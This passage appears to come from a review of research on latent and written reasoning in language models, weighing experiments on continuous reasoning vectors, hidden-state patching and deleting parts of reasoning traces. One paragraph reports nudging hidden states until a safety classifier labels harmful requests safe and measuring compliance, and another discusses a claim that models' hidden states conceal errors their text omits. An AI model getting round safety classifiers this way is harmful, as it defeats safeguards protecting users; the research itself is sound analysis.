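On this account, written arithmetic works partly because it loses information. But the argument covers only errors too small to change the token. An error large enough to turn 33 into 36 would appear in the text and stay there. Writing the token also doesn't fully remove the small errors, because later positions can still attend to the hidden states behind earlier tokens, which still contain them.

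Difficulties in training may explain as much. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) raised the number of Coconut's vectors from 6 to 21, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 31.3% and 33.5% with no upward trend. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 16.9% for Coconut with Qwen3-4B, a much more capable model than GPT-2. Direct answering scored 27.4% and written steps 83.1%. The Coconut model had the same question as the model that answered directly, plus six extra positions. Its lower score suggests that it never learned to use them, so the result is weak evidence of how much a vector can hold.

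### Changing the vectors

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* whether Coconut's answers depend on its vectors at all. They first reproduced Coconut's original GPT-2 scores to within a point, then trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, with five vectors each. In one experiment, they gave the models harmful requests, nudged the hidden states until a simple classifier labeled the request safe, and checked whether the model complied. Llama 3 8B complied 50% of the time when they nudged the hidden states of the written steps and 5% when they nudged the vectors. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

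They also swapped vectors between different questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice test. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with its own vectors and 61.0% with vectors from other questions. When they swapped written traces instead, its score fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping vectors changed 8 to 23% of the answers and swapping traces changed 53 to 75%.

The vectors evidently did little on MMLU, but the models had learned to use them on logic puzzles about made-up creatures, and nothing in that training would put useful information about a history question into a vector. The comparison with written traces is also uneven, because a trace from another question is readable text that supports a different answer and can mislead the model. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on MMLU questions whose correct answer was option C three times out of four. About 70%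 of its wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training. They take this as a sign that vectors encourage shortcuts, but the experiment compared two sets of training questions and did not compare vectors with written reasoning.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran similar tests on a model trained for the task it was tested on, choosing a good legal move in a chess position. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, first learned to write explanations in five sections. Four vectors then replaced the first two sections, while the model still wrote the other three. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for legal moves and, among those, for better ones. Its share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, whereas a model that wrote all five sections reached 52% after reinforcement learning. Both models played poorly, choosing the chess engine's preferred move 9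 or 10% of the time, about as often as someone picking legal moves at random.

Kshirsagar then replaced the vectors, both before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions, and on 1,000 positions for the final model. (In these runs the final model scored 58% undisturbed rather than 61%, because of small numerical differences between runs.)

| Content of the four positions | Before | After | After, 1,000 positions |
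|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The contents of the vectors made no measurable difference. The vectors hardly varied between boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is in the model's weights, which training with vectors helped to shape without teaching the model to use the vectors. The collapse with zeros probably happened because the input was unlike anything in the model's training. The experiment is limited evidence about written reasoning because each kind of training was run only once, the model still wrote three sections before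 every move, and the lead over the fully written version shrinks from nine points to about five when the score from 1,000 positions is used.

Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar results. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a model based on Qwen3-8B that alternates between text and vectors. On a set of mathematics problems, replacing the vectors with random ones lowered its score by 9.5 points, skipping them lowered it by 19, and replacing them with zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. Its developers conclude that the vectors matter. But they had selected problems that the model solved with its original vectors, so interfering with the vectors could only lower the score.

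Patterns inside the vectors can't replace tests like these. One group reported that CODI's vectors alternate between storing results and computing with them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared models of this type with controls, including one that kept Coconut's staged training but replaced each vector with a fixed learned input. Kshirsagar reported that the alternating pattern also appeared in the controls.

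### Back towards tokens

Several methods from 2026 return to tokens or combine them with vectors. Chang and colleagues argue that continuous vectors are hard to train because they have no fixed targets to be compared with, so errors build up and the vectors drift or become alike. They turn written solutions into images, compress each image into a short series of vectors, and replace every vector with the nearest of 10,000 stored ones. The stored vectors become new tokens that the model learns to write. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 62.2% on GSM8K using an average of 6.5 reasoning tokens, compared with 119.8 for ordinary written steps.

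Capacity doesn't seem to limit how well these models perform. Each token is one choice among 10,000 stored vectors and carries at most 13.3 bits, so a whole trace holds no more than about 86 bits. Coconut's six continuous vectors can hold thousands of times as much, yet it scored 16.9% with the same base model. Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the new tokens' advantage over Coconut, but they reached 47.4% without it. Enlarging the set of stored vectors beyond 10,000 also brought no further improvement.

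*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten et al., 2026) kept the vectors continuous but trained each one to encode a written step exactly. The target is a weighted list of the tokens in the step, and each token weighs 0.9 times as much as the one before. For "12 + 12", the token "12" gets a total weight of 0.668 and "+" gets 0.332. For "12 12 +", the weights are 0.701 and 0.299, so the order is recoverable. Equal weights would give two thirds and one third for both orderings.

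MUX beat written steps in 15 of 32 comparisons on mathematics. On GSM8K, it scored 48.1% with GPT-2, compared with 44.1% for written steps, and 68.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 71.7%. Its training targets contain no information beyond what is in the written steps, so it is hard to attribute the wins to information that words leave out. The researchers suggest that this kind of training helps models generalise.

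MUX also provides the best evidence that a vector can represent several paths. One of its two search tasks was to put plus or minus signs in front of a set of numbers to reach the smallest total that isn't negative. The model had one vector per number, too few to try the combinations one by one, and it scored 99.6% against 84.6% for written steps. On the other task, a version of the card game 24, it scored 88.7% against 84.3%. Coconut scored 92.8% on the signs task and 78.6% on the card game. But the researchers describe each vector as having to encode a step that lists every new partial result at that depth, so the model doesn't have to discover parallel search on its own.

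Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, keep the text and insert vectors only where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. They attribute Coconut's failures to feeding hidden states from the top layer into the bottom layer, which was trained on word vectors that differ from those states. They therefore blend each hidden state with an average of the vectors of likely next words. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method averaged 70.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 61.7% for written steps and 41.5% for Coconut.

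The gain of nearly nine points over ordinary text may not mean that text was losing information, because the written baseline was weak. It scored 49.5% on GSM8K, whereas Suleymanzade and colleagues list 71.7% for the same size of Llama after training on an enlarged version of the problems. Each inserted vector also gives the model extra computation at a difficult point, so a blank token there might also have helped.

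### The same weights with and without words

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason in words or vectors. Vectors may do better because of the staged training, as they did on ProsQA, or worse only because the model never learned to use them. A more informative test keeps the same weights and changes how the model reasons. Hao and colleagues did this on ProsQA by varying how many steps the trained Coconut model took in vectors before it switched to words. Accuracy rose with the number of vectors, but the last stage of the model's training included no written steps, so it was out of practice at writing them.

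*TARPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. Its method lets a model choose at each step between a written token and a soft token, which is an average of the vectors of the most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It combines the two because soft tokens are the same every time, and reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 62.9% on five mathematics tests, only 0.4 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning on text.

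One baseline used models with no extra training, reasoning entirely in soft tokens. A soft token preserves the main alternatives and their probabilities, which a written token drops. If the models needed that information, their scores should have improved. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.1% with written tokens and 56.2% with soft ones. The 3-billion model gained 1.9 points and the 1.5-billion model lost 3.4. These models had never learned to read mixtures of tokens, and *Rationale Distribution Distillation* cites an analysis in which the most likely token in the mixture dominated the next prediction, so they may have ignored the rest. A model trained on such mixtures from the start might still benefit.

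Written tokens had a clear advantage when the models could try each problem 32 times. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.4% of the problems at least once with written tokens, but only 65.0% with soft tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that written reasoning remains better on tasks that depend on random sampling. Choosing a word at random rules out the other options for that attempt, but a later attempt can choose one of them.

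## Correct answers in the hidden states of wrong reasoning

Models that reason in continuous vectors need special training, so it is hard to judge from their scores what an ordinary model's written reasoning leaves out. Mehrafarin and colleagues had two ordinary models write their usual solutions and looked for correct answers in the hidden states that produced the text.

They asked each model all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K twice, once with a prompt to reason step by step and once with a prompt to give only the final number. They then patched hidden states from every token of the written solution, at about half of the layers, into the answer-only run. Each patch went into the last position of the prompt, which produces the first token of the answer. Patches there changed the output most. The model then generated up to 400 more tokens, and a patch counted as successful if the last number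 matched the official answer.

These are the percentages of correct answers, with the percentage of questions for which at least one patch succeeded:

| Model | Written steps | Direct answering | At least one successful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 8.7 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2 | 19.8 | 99.7 |

In the patching runs, Llama's written solution ended in a wrong answer on 211 questions. For 205 of them, at least one hidden state from the wrong solution produced the right answer when patched into the direct run.

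One of these questions produced a real omission like the one in the crates example. Imma has 3 cats and feeds them twice a day with 60 grams of food, and the task is to find how long 720 grams will last. In its written solution, the model multiplied 2 by 60, divided 720 by 120 and answered 6 days, leaving out the number of cats. When the researchers copied a hidden state from the word "need", near the start of that solution, into the direct run, the model wrote a new calculation that included the three cats and answered 2 days.

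Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single hidden state can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written solution fails. In the cats problem, though, the question was also in the direct run's input, and it mentions the three cats. The copied state came from the 13th token, before the solution had gone wrong. Copying it may only have made the model try again.

### Thousands of attempts per question

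Llama's solutions averaged about 170 tokens, so each question got roughly 2,800 patches. Most patches failed. Depending on the layer, the average success rate was 18% to 33% for Llama and 24% to 35% for Qwen. When Llama's written solution was wrong, the median success rate was 8.1%, or a couple of hundred successful patches on a typical question. That is too many to be flukes, but "at least one" success is an easy standard to meet with so many attempts.

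Models can meet this standard without any patching. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 8B, a slightly older model, wrote 10,000 solutions to each of 128 GSM8K questions and reached the official answer at least once on every question. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B missed 186 geometry problems when it always took the most likely token, but 16 random attempts at each included a right answer for 79% of them. So a model that fails a question once can often solve it on another try, and a patch may succeed for the same reason if it leads the model to a different line of reasoning.

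Some of the official answers are also wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, including questions that contradict themselves. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Llama 3 8B reached 128 official answers, one of which was wrong. A perfect solver would probably match fewer than 99.5% of the official answers, so some of the successful patches presumably produced a wrong answer that happened to match the official one.

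The control with random vectors addresses part of this problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues ran it on about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions, and 20.7% still worked, so most successes depended on what was in the copied state. With partly random vectors that had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original state, 67.0% still worked.

But 20.7% of 65,000 is over 13,000 successes, or about 135 per question. Unless a few easy questions account for nearly all of them, patching in random vectors would also produce the right answer at least once for a large share of questions. Random vectors are also a weak control because they are unlike anything the model normally computes. A hidden state from the solution to a different question would be a stronger control. If it worked nearly as well, the patch could not be supplying the answer to the question being tested.

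### Answers or fresh starts

The text that followed each patch gives a better idea of what the patch did. Llama often ignored the instruction to show no steps. After a patch, it was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, 51.8% when it wrote mainly equations, and 36.6% when it wrote a single abbreviated step. The most common result was a bare answer, and only 10.8% of those were correct, barely more than the 8.7% it scored with no patch. Given how often each kind of text occurred, the model wrote out at least some working after about four in five successful patches.

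A general push towards reasoning can produce most of this gain. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into separate features, to find features that were more active when a model reasoned in writing. They boosted one such feature in Llama 3.1 8B, only as it produced the first token of a direct answer. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and the average length of its answers rose from 17 tokens to 83. With a prompt to reason, it scored 79.3% and wrote 234 tokens. The researchers boosted the same feature for every question, so the intervention couldn't have contained the answer to any of them.

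*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) reports that when Google's PaLM 2 started with a less likely first token and then continued normally, it often wrote out its reasoning without being asked to.

The patches that worked best on Qwen were in the 28th and last layer, with a success rate of 35.3%. A patch there can directly change only the first token of the answer, because no higher layer processes the copied state and later positions don't use the last layer's output. The patch therefore has the same effect as making the model start its answer with a token from the written solution, and it adds no information that wasn't already in the text. One of the Llama examples works this way. The model had to work out how much profit Josh made on a house he repaired and sold, and the written solution gave $120,000. The researchers copied in the last-layer state for the word "increases".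 The model began its answer with "increases", continued for three short sentences and got the right profit, $70,000.

Patches in lower layers can pass on more than a word, and Llama's best results came from layer 17 of 32, where 32.7% of patches succeeded. But hidden states from the end of the solution worked worst, which is hard to explain if the patches were delivering finished answers, because the model has done most of the calculation by then. For Llama, the success rate fell from 33.6% in the first quarter of the solution to 22.0% in the last, and for Qwen from 36.0% to 23.2%. When Llama had enough room to write, copying from one fixed position and layer in the first quarter solved 80% of the questions, close to its score with ordinary written reasoning. No location in a later quarter solved more than 24%. States from the last quarter did better than early ones only when the model had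 fewer than 25 tokens to write in, and then only after a search over 50 or more locations.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, a study of multi-step arithmetic, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) argue that models work out their answers bit by bit as they write. That would explain why an early hidden state can help a model get started but rarely provides a number.

Success also depended on the kind of word the state came from. States from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time in Llama and 47.4% in Qwen, while states from the numbers that go into a calculation succeeded 13.2% and 11.5% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that words encode broader information about the problem than mathematical symbols do. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a state from a verb makes the model continue in prose, whereas a state from a number makes it write a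 number and stop. Between 69% and 81% of Llama's patches from numeric tokens led to bare answers. States from numbers also succeeded less often when they led to full reasoning, however. Numbers may come later in the solution on average, which would account for some of that remaining difference.

The best candidates for a hidden answer are cases where a patch from a wrong solution produced the correct number and nothing else. In one example from Mehrafarin and colleagues, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, at $3 for a pack of five. He needs 20 candles, so he pays $12. The written solution counted the wrong number of candles, but the model answered "12" after a patch from the word "pack". Since 12 is also the older boy's age, the model could have given that number without calculating the cost.

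### Signs of an error

Hidden states can also show that a solution is wrong without containing the right one. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a hidden state at the end of a solution whether its answer was wrong. Given one right and one wrong solution from Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier identified the wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate on the larger models in Mehrafarin and colleagues' study, at 81% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. When asked, Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence in its wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.87 for its correct ones.

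After only the first step of a solution, a classifier that used hidden states ranked pairs correctly 79% of the time, compared with 59% for one that used the text. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model conceals what it knows, but their text classifier only weighs which words occur, so it can't follow an argument or check a sum. A better classifier might find more in the same text. The hidden-state signal may also partly reflect how hard the question seems to the model. Wrong solutions did get higher error scores than right ones to the same question, but in Qwen2.5-14B the difference was small.

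The researchers also tried to repair wrong solutions by copying in hidden states from correct ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, this lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of states lowered it to zero. With the 7B model, copying made no difference and blending lowered accuracy from 33% to 7%. These percentages are rough because the researchers could use only the few questions on which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions. Still, copying states from a correct solution evidently doesn't automatically transfer the answer to another run. Mehrafarin and colleagues had more success when they changed a single state before the model had written anything, so it could still work through the problem from the start.

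### One direction for each question

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a November 2026 follow-up by two of the same researchers, covers 9,120 questions from 25 tasks: GSM8K, a set of yes/no questions called StrategyQA, and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The researchers again patched the states from each written solution into a direct run, this time in only three late layers. They called a state "recovering" if the patch gave the official answer and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

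For each question, they averaged the recovering states into a vector c⁺ and the failed states into a vector c⁻, and combined them into a direction:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5 · c⁻

The two averages point in similar directions, about 27° apart in Llama and 21° in Qwen, so subtracting half of c⁻ moves the target away from the failed states. The researchers then ran the direct prompt again. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the hidden state at the last position to point along d, without changing its length. The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks, in percent, and the average number of tokens per answer.

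| Condition | Llama, accuracy | Llama, tokens | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 46 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 197 | 77 | 245 |
| Rotated to c⁺ | 80 | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Rotated to d | 85 | 19 | 86 | 19 |
| Rotated to c⁻ | 9 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Rotated to the average d for the task | 46 | 8 | 50 | 15 |

Rotating one hidden state gave better results than written reasoning, with about a tenth of the text. It also produced the right answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without written reasoning, and on 70% of such questions for Qwen. The researchers conclude that writing out a full chain of thought is not the shortest way to reach the answer.

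### The answer key in the direction

However, the comparison with written reasoning is uneven. A model that reasons in writing gets one attempt and no help. To build the direction for a question, the researchers needed a written solution, a patch for every token in it, and the official answer to sort the results. A fairer comparison would also use the answer key to choose among many written solutions. When Yuan and colleagues did this with 12 solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 70% to 91%.

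On questions with only two possible answers, the sorting can put the answer into the direction. Suppose a model's computation favours neither yes nor no, and some of the copied states happen to make it write "yes" and others "no". If the official answer is yes, the "yes" states count as recovering. Their average will tend to make the model write "yes", and subtracting the "no" states strengthens the effect. The model then gets the question right even though its own computation didn't favour the right answer. The same can happen with the letters of a multiple-choice question.

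The results fit this explanation. On Boolean Expressions, which asks whether a logical formula is true or false, Llama scored 100% after the rotation and wrote three tokens per question, while written reasoning scored 84%. Rotating the state towards the failed average brought it down to 7%. A model with no information about the answer would score about 50%, so at 7% it must have been reliably giving the wrong answer or failing to give one. (The researchers counted an output with no readable answer as wrong, which probably explains some of the drop.)

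Causal Judgement, a set of yes/no questions about what caused an event, provides a clearer case. The researchers trained a classifier for each task to tell recovering states from failed ones on questions it had not seen. Averaged over all tasks, it ranked pairs correctly 84% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen, so the two kinds of state usually differ in some general way. On Causal Judgement, the figure for Qwen was only 52%, close to chance. Yet the directions raised Qwen's accuracy on this task from 56% to 86%. If the recovering states had no detectable feature in common, the gain most likely came from knowing which states to average for each question.

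The answer key is less able to supply the answer itself when the answer can be any number, because the model usually has to calculate it. The key still helps on these tasks, since it is used to pick out states that lead to good working. On GSM8K, Llama wrote 39 tokens per question after the rotation and scored 86%, against 85% for written reasoning. Qwen wrote 52 and scored 83%, against 90%. Over the three tasks with numerical answers, the directions scored about nine points higher than written reasoning for Llama and about five points lower for Qwen. On the six tasks with two possible answers, they scored 11 or 12 points higher for both models.

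Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the overall gain, even though the researchers tested the average on the same questions they had used to build it. Accuracy still rose on the two tasks that need the most calculation. On GSM8K, the average direction raised Llama's score from 9% to 32% and Qwen's from 20% to 44%, and on Multistep Arithmetic both models rose from almost nothing to over 40%. Accuracy fell on many of the other tasks, including StrategyQA, where Llama went from 64% to 45%.

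We would expect this pattern if each direction combined a general push to write out steps with a push towards one particular answer. The general push is the same for every question, so it remains after averaging and helps with arithmetic. The push towards an answer favours "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, so averaging largely cancels it out. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering. They hope better training will make such predictions possible, but to predict the right direction for a yes/no question, a model would in effect have to answer the question first.

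Written reasoning lowered accuracy on a few tasks. On Movie Recommendation, which asks for a film similar to four others, Llama scored 63% directly and 53% with reasoning. On Ruin Names, which asks for the funniest misspelling of a name, it scored 71% directly and 62% with reasoning. For one question about the band Counting Crows, it chose the right answer, "counting brows", when it answered directly. With reasoning, it identified "counting brows" as a play on words but rated another option as cleverer and answered incorrectly. The text contained both the correct option and the reason for choosing it, so the error came from a poor comparison of the options rather than a missing detail.

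### Computed, or only within reach

Both studies show that a wrong written solution is a poor guide to what a model can work out from a question. Changing one hidden state before the first word is often enough to make a model that wrote a wrong answer produce the right one. In most of the arithmetic cases, though, the model calculated the right answer after the change, in words and equations and with access to the question, so there is little sign that it had already found the solution. Writing also had not destroyed any information the model needed, because its hidden states are determined by the question and the written text.

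Showing that a model had computed an answer but failed to write it down would require a different result. States from a wrong solution would have to make the model give the right answer without further working, and do so more often than states from solutions to other questions. When Llama answered without working after a patch, it was right 10.8% of the time, about two percentage points more than with no patch. Most of the solutions behind that figure were correct, and many of the patches used states from tokens at or after the point where the model had already written the answer.

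## Deleting parts of a reasoning trace

Researchers can also test what a written solution contributes by removing words from it and checking whether the model still gets the answer. An early version of this test kept the model from writing the useful words at all. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words from a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got nothing right for most shift sizes. When it decoded one letter per line, its accuracy averaged 32%. The researchers then told it to follow the same steps but write an asterisk instead of each decoded letter. In a second version, they also told it to think of the right letter without writing it down. In both versions, its accuracy was about the same as when it answered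 directly.

GPT-4 evidently needed to write out the letters, and an instruction to think silently did not make up for leaving them out. But this was a single task with a model that is now old, and GPT-4 could give the right answer even when the letters were wrong. With a shift of 13 and common words, it gave the right word 70 times out of 100, and in 55 of those 70 cases the letters it had written spelled something else. The researchers suspect that it could also decode this cipher from memory, because the cipher is common online.

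Later studies let the model finish its reasoning and delete parts of it afterwards. The model then reads the shortened trace afresh, so its hidden states reflect only what remains. This tests what a model needs to read in order to give the answer, which may be much less than it needed to write in order to find it. (Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns of a long conversation raises separate questions, as *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) points out.)

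### Letters, digits and stated answers

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected ten traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. They replaced parts of each trace with black squares and gave it back to the model that had written it. They added "Thus, the answer is" to the end to force the model to answer at once, because a model that is free to write can start reasoning again. With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% of the problems when it was free to write and none when it had to answer immediately.

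These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with and without the question in view:

| Masked in the trace | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| The stated answer | 73.3 | 63.7 |
| All letters and the stated answer | 68.1 | 18.8 |
| All digits, including the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

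Chen and colleagues conclude that the prose in a mathematical trace is redundant and the numbers are essential. Masking the letters raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but 300 traces from only 30 problems are too few to support a strong conclusion about that increase.

The fourth row of the table qualifies the first conclusion. When the model could see neither the question nor the stated answer, masking the letters as well lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 18.8%. The prose therefore contained useful information, such as what each number stood for, and was redundant only when the model could see the question or the stated answer.

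The model's 0% accuracy with digits masked is also not very surprising. Masking every digit hides the answer and nearly all of the calculation, so the model has to solve a competition problem in one go. It solved 4% of the problems when given no trace at all.

For mathematics, the order of the lines in each trace hardly mattered. GPT-OSS-120B still scored 90.9% when the researchers shuffled them. When they shuffled all the words, it scored 62.2%, and two other models scored 77.7% and 89.7%. Words in random order no longer form an argument, so the models were probably finding a result in the text rather than following the reasoning that led to it. Order mattered much more on programming problems, where the answer is a whole program. Shuffling the words lowered OLMo-3.1-32B's score from 55.9% to 0.25%.

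### Copying the answer

One of the traces that Chen and colleagues print shows how easily a model could copy its answer. The problem is to find the sum of all number bases that meet a certain condition. The trace gives two, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70. It then includes a check and repeats the result, so 70 appears seven times as the answer. If we mask every 70, the trace still contains "21+49 =", so the model only has to do one addition. The 73.3% in the table therefore doesn't show that the model could redo the reasoning in most cases, since it may often have needed only the last step.

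Chen and colleagues present an experiment as evidence that models don't just pick the most frequent candidate answer. They inserted "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. But 123 was the same in every trace and was unrelated to the calculation around it, so a model that copied whatever number the calculation led up to would have ignored it too.

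*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) used more plausible wrong answers. The texts were reference solutions to GSM8K problems, and each solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia put errors into the last third of each solution, including that line, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. Without the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been repeating the final line, so testing only the complete solutions would have made the last reasoning steps seem more important than they were.

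Garcia then combined correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect final lines. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 95% with wrong steps and the right final line, but 40% with right steps and a wrong final line. In a separate test of right steps with a wrong final line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong stated answer every time. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models, especially larger ones, could answer correctly after a corrupted trace, even when the researchers had removed the question. These models must have used the rest of the trace to correct the error, rather than just copying an answer.

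Garcia's results are about models reading a finished solution. While the models were writing their own solutions, fewer than 5% of final answers were already fixed at an early stage, so the steps probably did matter during writing. In deletion studies, a model can still answer correctly after heavy cuts to a trace simply because the remaining text contains the answer. If the crates solution ends with "so the shop owes 132", a model can answer 132 from that line alone, and its correct answer doesn't show whether the rest of the text was complete.

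### Pruning by entropy

Researchers who want shorter traces need a rule for choosing what to delete, and many use entropy. The entropy of a token measures how uncertain the model was just before it wrote that token:

H_i = −Σ p_i(t) · log p_i(t)

Here p_i(t) is the probability of token t at position i, and the sum runs over the candidate tokens. After "12 + 6 + 15 =", a good model is almost certain to write 33, so the entropy is close to zero. At the start of a sentence, it might be equally likely to write "So", "But", "Wait" or "Therefore", which gives an entropy of 2 bits with a base-2 logarithm. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that many high-entropy tokens are connectors like these. Some methods delete low-entropy text because it is predictable, while others delete high-entropy text because it is noise.

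*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares both rules with deletion at random, which most earlier studies had not done. The researchers used six models from the GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with about 4 to 120 billion parameters. The questions came from three years of AIME, MATH-500, the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each model wrote eight traces per question. The researchers calculated entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at each position, kept between 1% and 90% of the trace in its original order, and had the model answer immediately. They divided its accuracy with the shortened trace by its accuracy with the full trace.

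When the researchers deleted whole sentences, neither rule reliably beat random deletion. On AIME 2025, with between 1% and 30% of the trace left, GPT-OSS-20B kept on average 62% of its full accuracy after random deletion, 45% when the highest-entropy sentences were kept, and 29% when the lowest-entropy ones were kept. The researchers say that entropy offered no advantage in any setting, but their tables contain small exceptions. The tables also show one large advantage for a different rule, keeping the sentences richest in digits. On AIME 2026, the smallest Gemma model kept 79% of its accuracy on average with those sentences, against 43% with random ones.

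Random deletion probably does well partly because traces repeat themselves. The researchers left stated answers in place. If a trace states its answer in seven sentences, like the one about number bases, and half of all sentences are deleted at random, at least one of the seven survives 127 times out of 128. Even when only a tenth of the sentences remain, at least one survives about half the time. The trace also matters less on the science questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.2% on GPQA-Diamond with its trace and 44.4% without one.

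Deleting single tokens gave a different result. Keeping low-entropy tokens usually worked better than keeping random ones on the mathematics problems, but the advantage mostly disappeared on logic and science. The researchers attribute this to numbers, since the next digit in a calculation is often nearly certain and a rule that keeps low-entropy tokens therefore keeps many of the numbers. When they excluded numbers from the low-entropy tokens they kept, accuracy on mathematics collapsed.

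Numbers alone weren't enough, however. One question asked for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27. Given only the 10% of the trace with the lowest entropy, a jumble of digits, operators and a few letters, the model answered correctly. Given only a string of digits, it answered 729, although "27" appeared in the string several times. So the model needed some of the surrounding text to tell which number was the answer.

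### The same words with their original hidden states

In a second version of the token experiment, the researchers kept the same words but replaced the hidden states of every remaining token, in every layer at once, with hidden states saved from a run over the full trace (activation patching).

The difference was large. On AIME 2025, the models needed 50–70% of the trace to keep over 90% of their full accuracy when the researchers retained low-entropy tokens and let the model compute new hidden states. With the original states, 20–30% was enough. The researchers also give averages over the six models, which are slightly lower for these tokens. The table shows the percentage of the trace that the models needed to keep at least 90% of their accuracy:

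| Tokens kept | New hidden states | Original hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 100 | 9 |
| Low entropy | 47 | 22 |
| Random | 73 | 32 |
| High entropy | 93 | 78 |
| Low entropy, without numbers | 100 | 70 |

The saved state at a token contains more than the token, but the extra content came from the text that the researchers had deleted. This result therefore doesn't show that hidden states hold something the full text leaves out. When the model first read "33" in a full solution to the crates problem, attention let it draw on the three deliveries, the damage and every step so far. If we delete those lines and run the model again, "33" is just a number after a few fragments. Putting the original state back restores some of what the deleted lines contributed.

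The experiment therefore compares a shortened text with the same shortened text plus a partial record of the full one. Both are measured against the full text with nothing patched, which counts as 100% by definition. The experiment measures what a model loses when someone shortens its trace, and it isn't evidence that the full trace lacked anything.

If the full text lacked something the model needed, we might expect the patched versions to beat it, and occasionally they did. With numbers and their original states, accuracy was higher than with the full trace in 8.6% of the settings, by about 3% on average, but only a quarter of these cases were statistically clear. Leaving out distracting text could also produce gains of that size.

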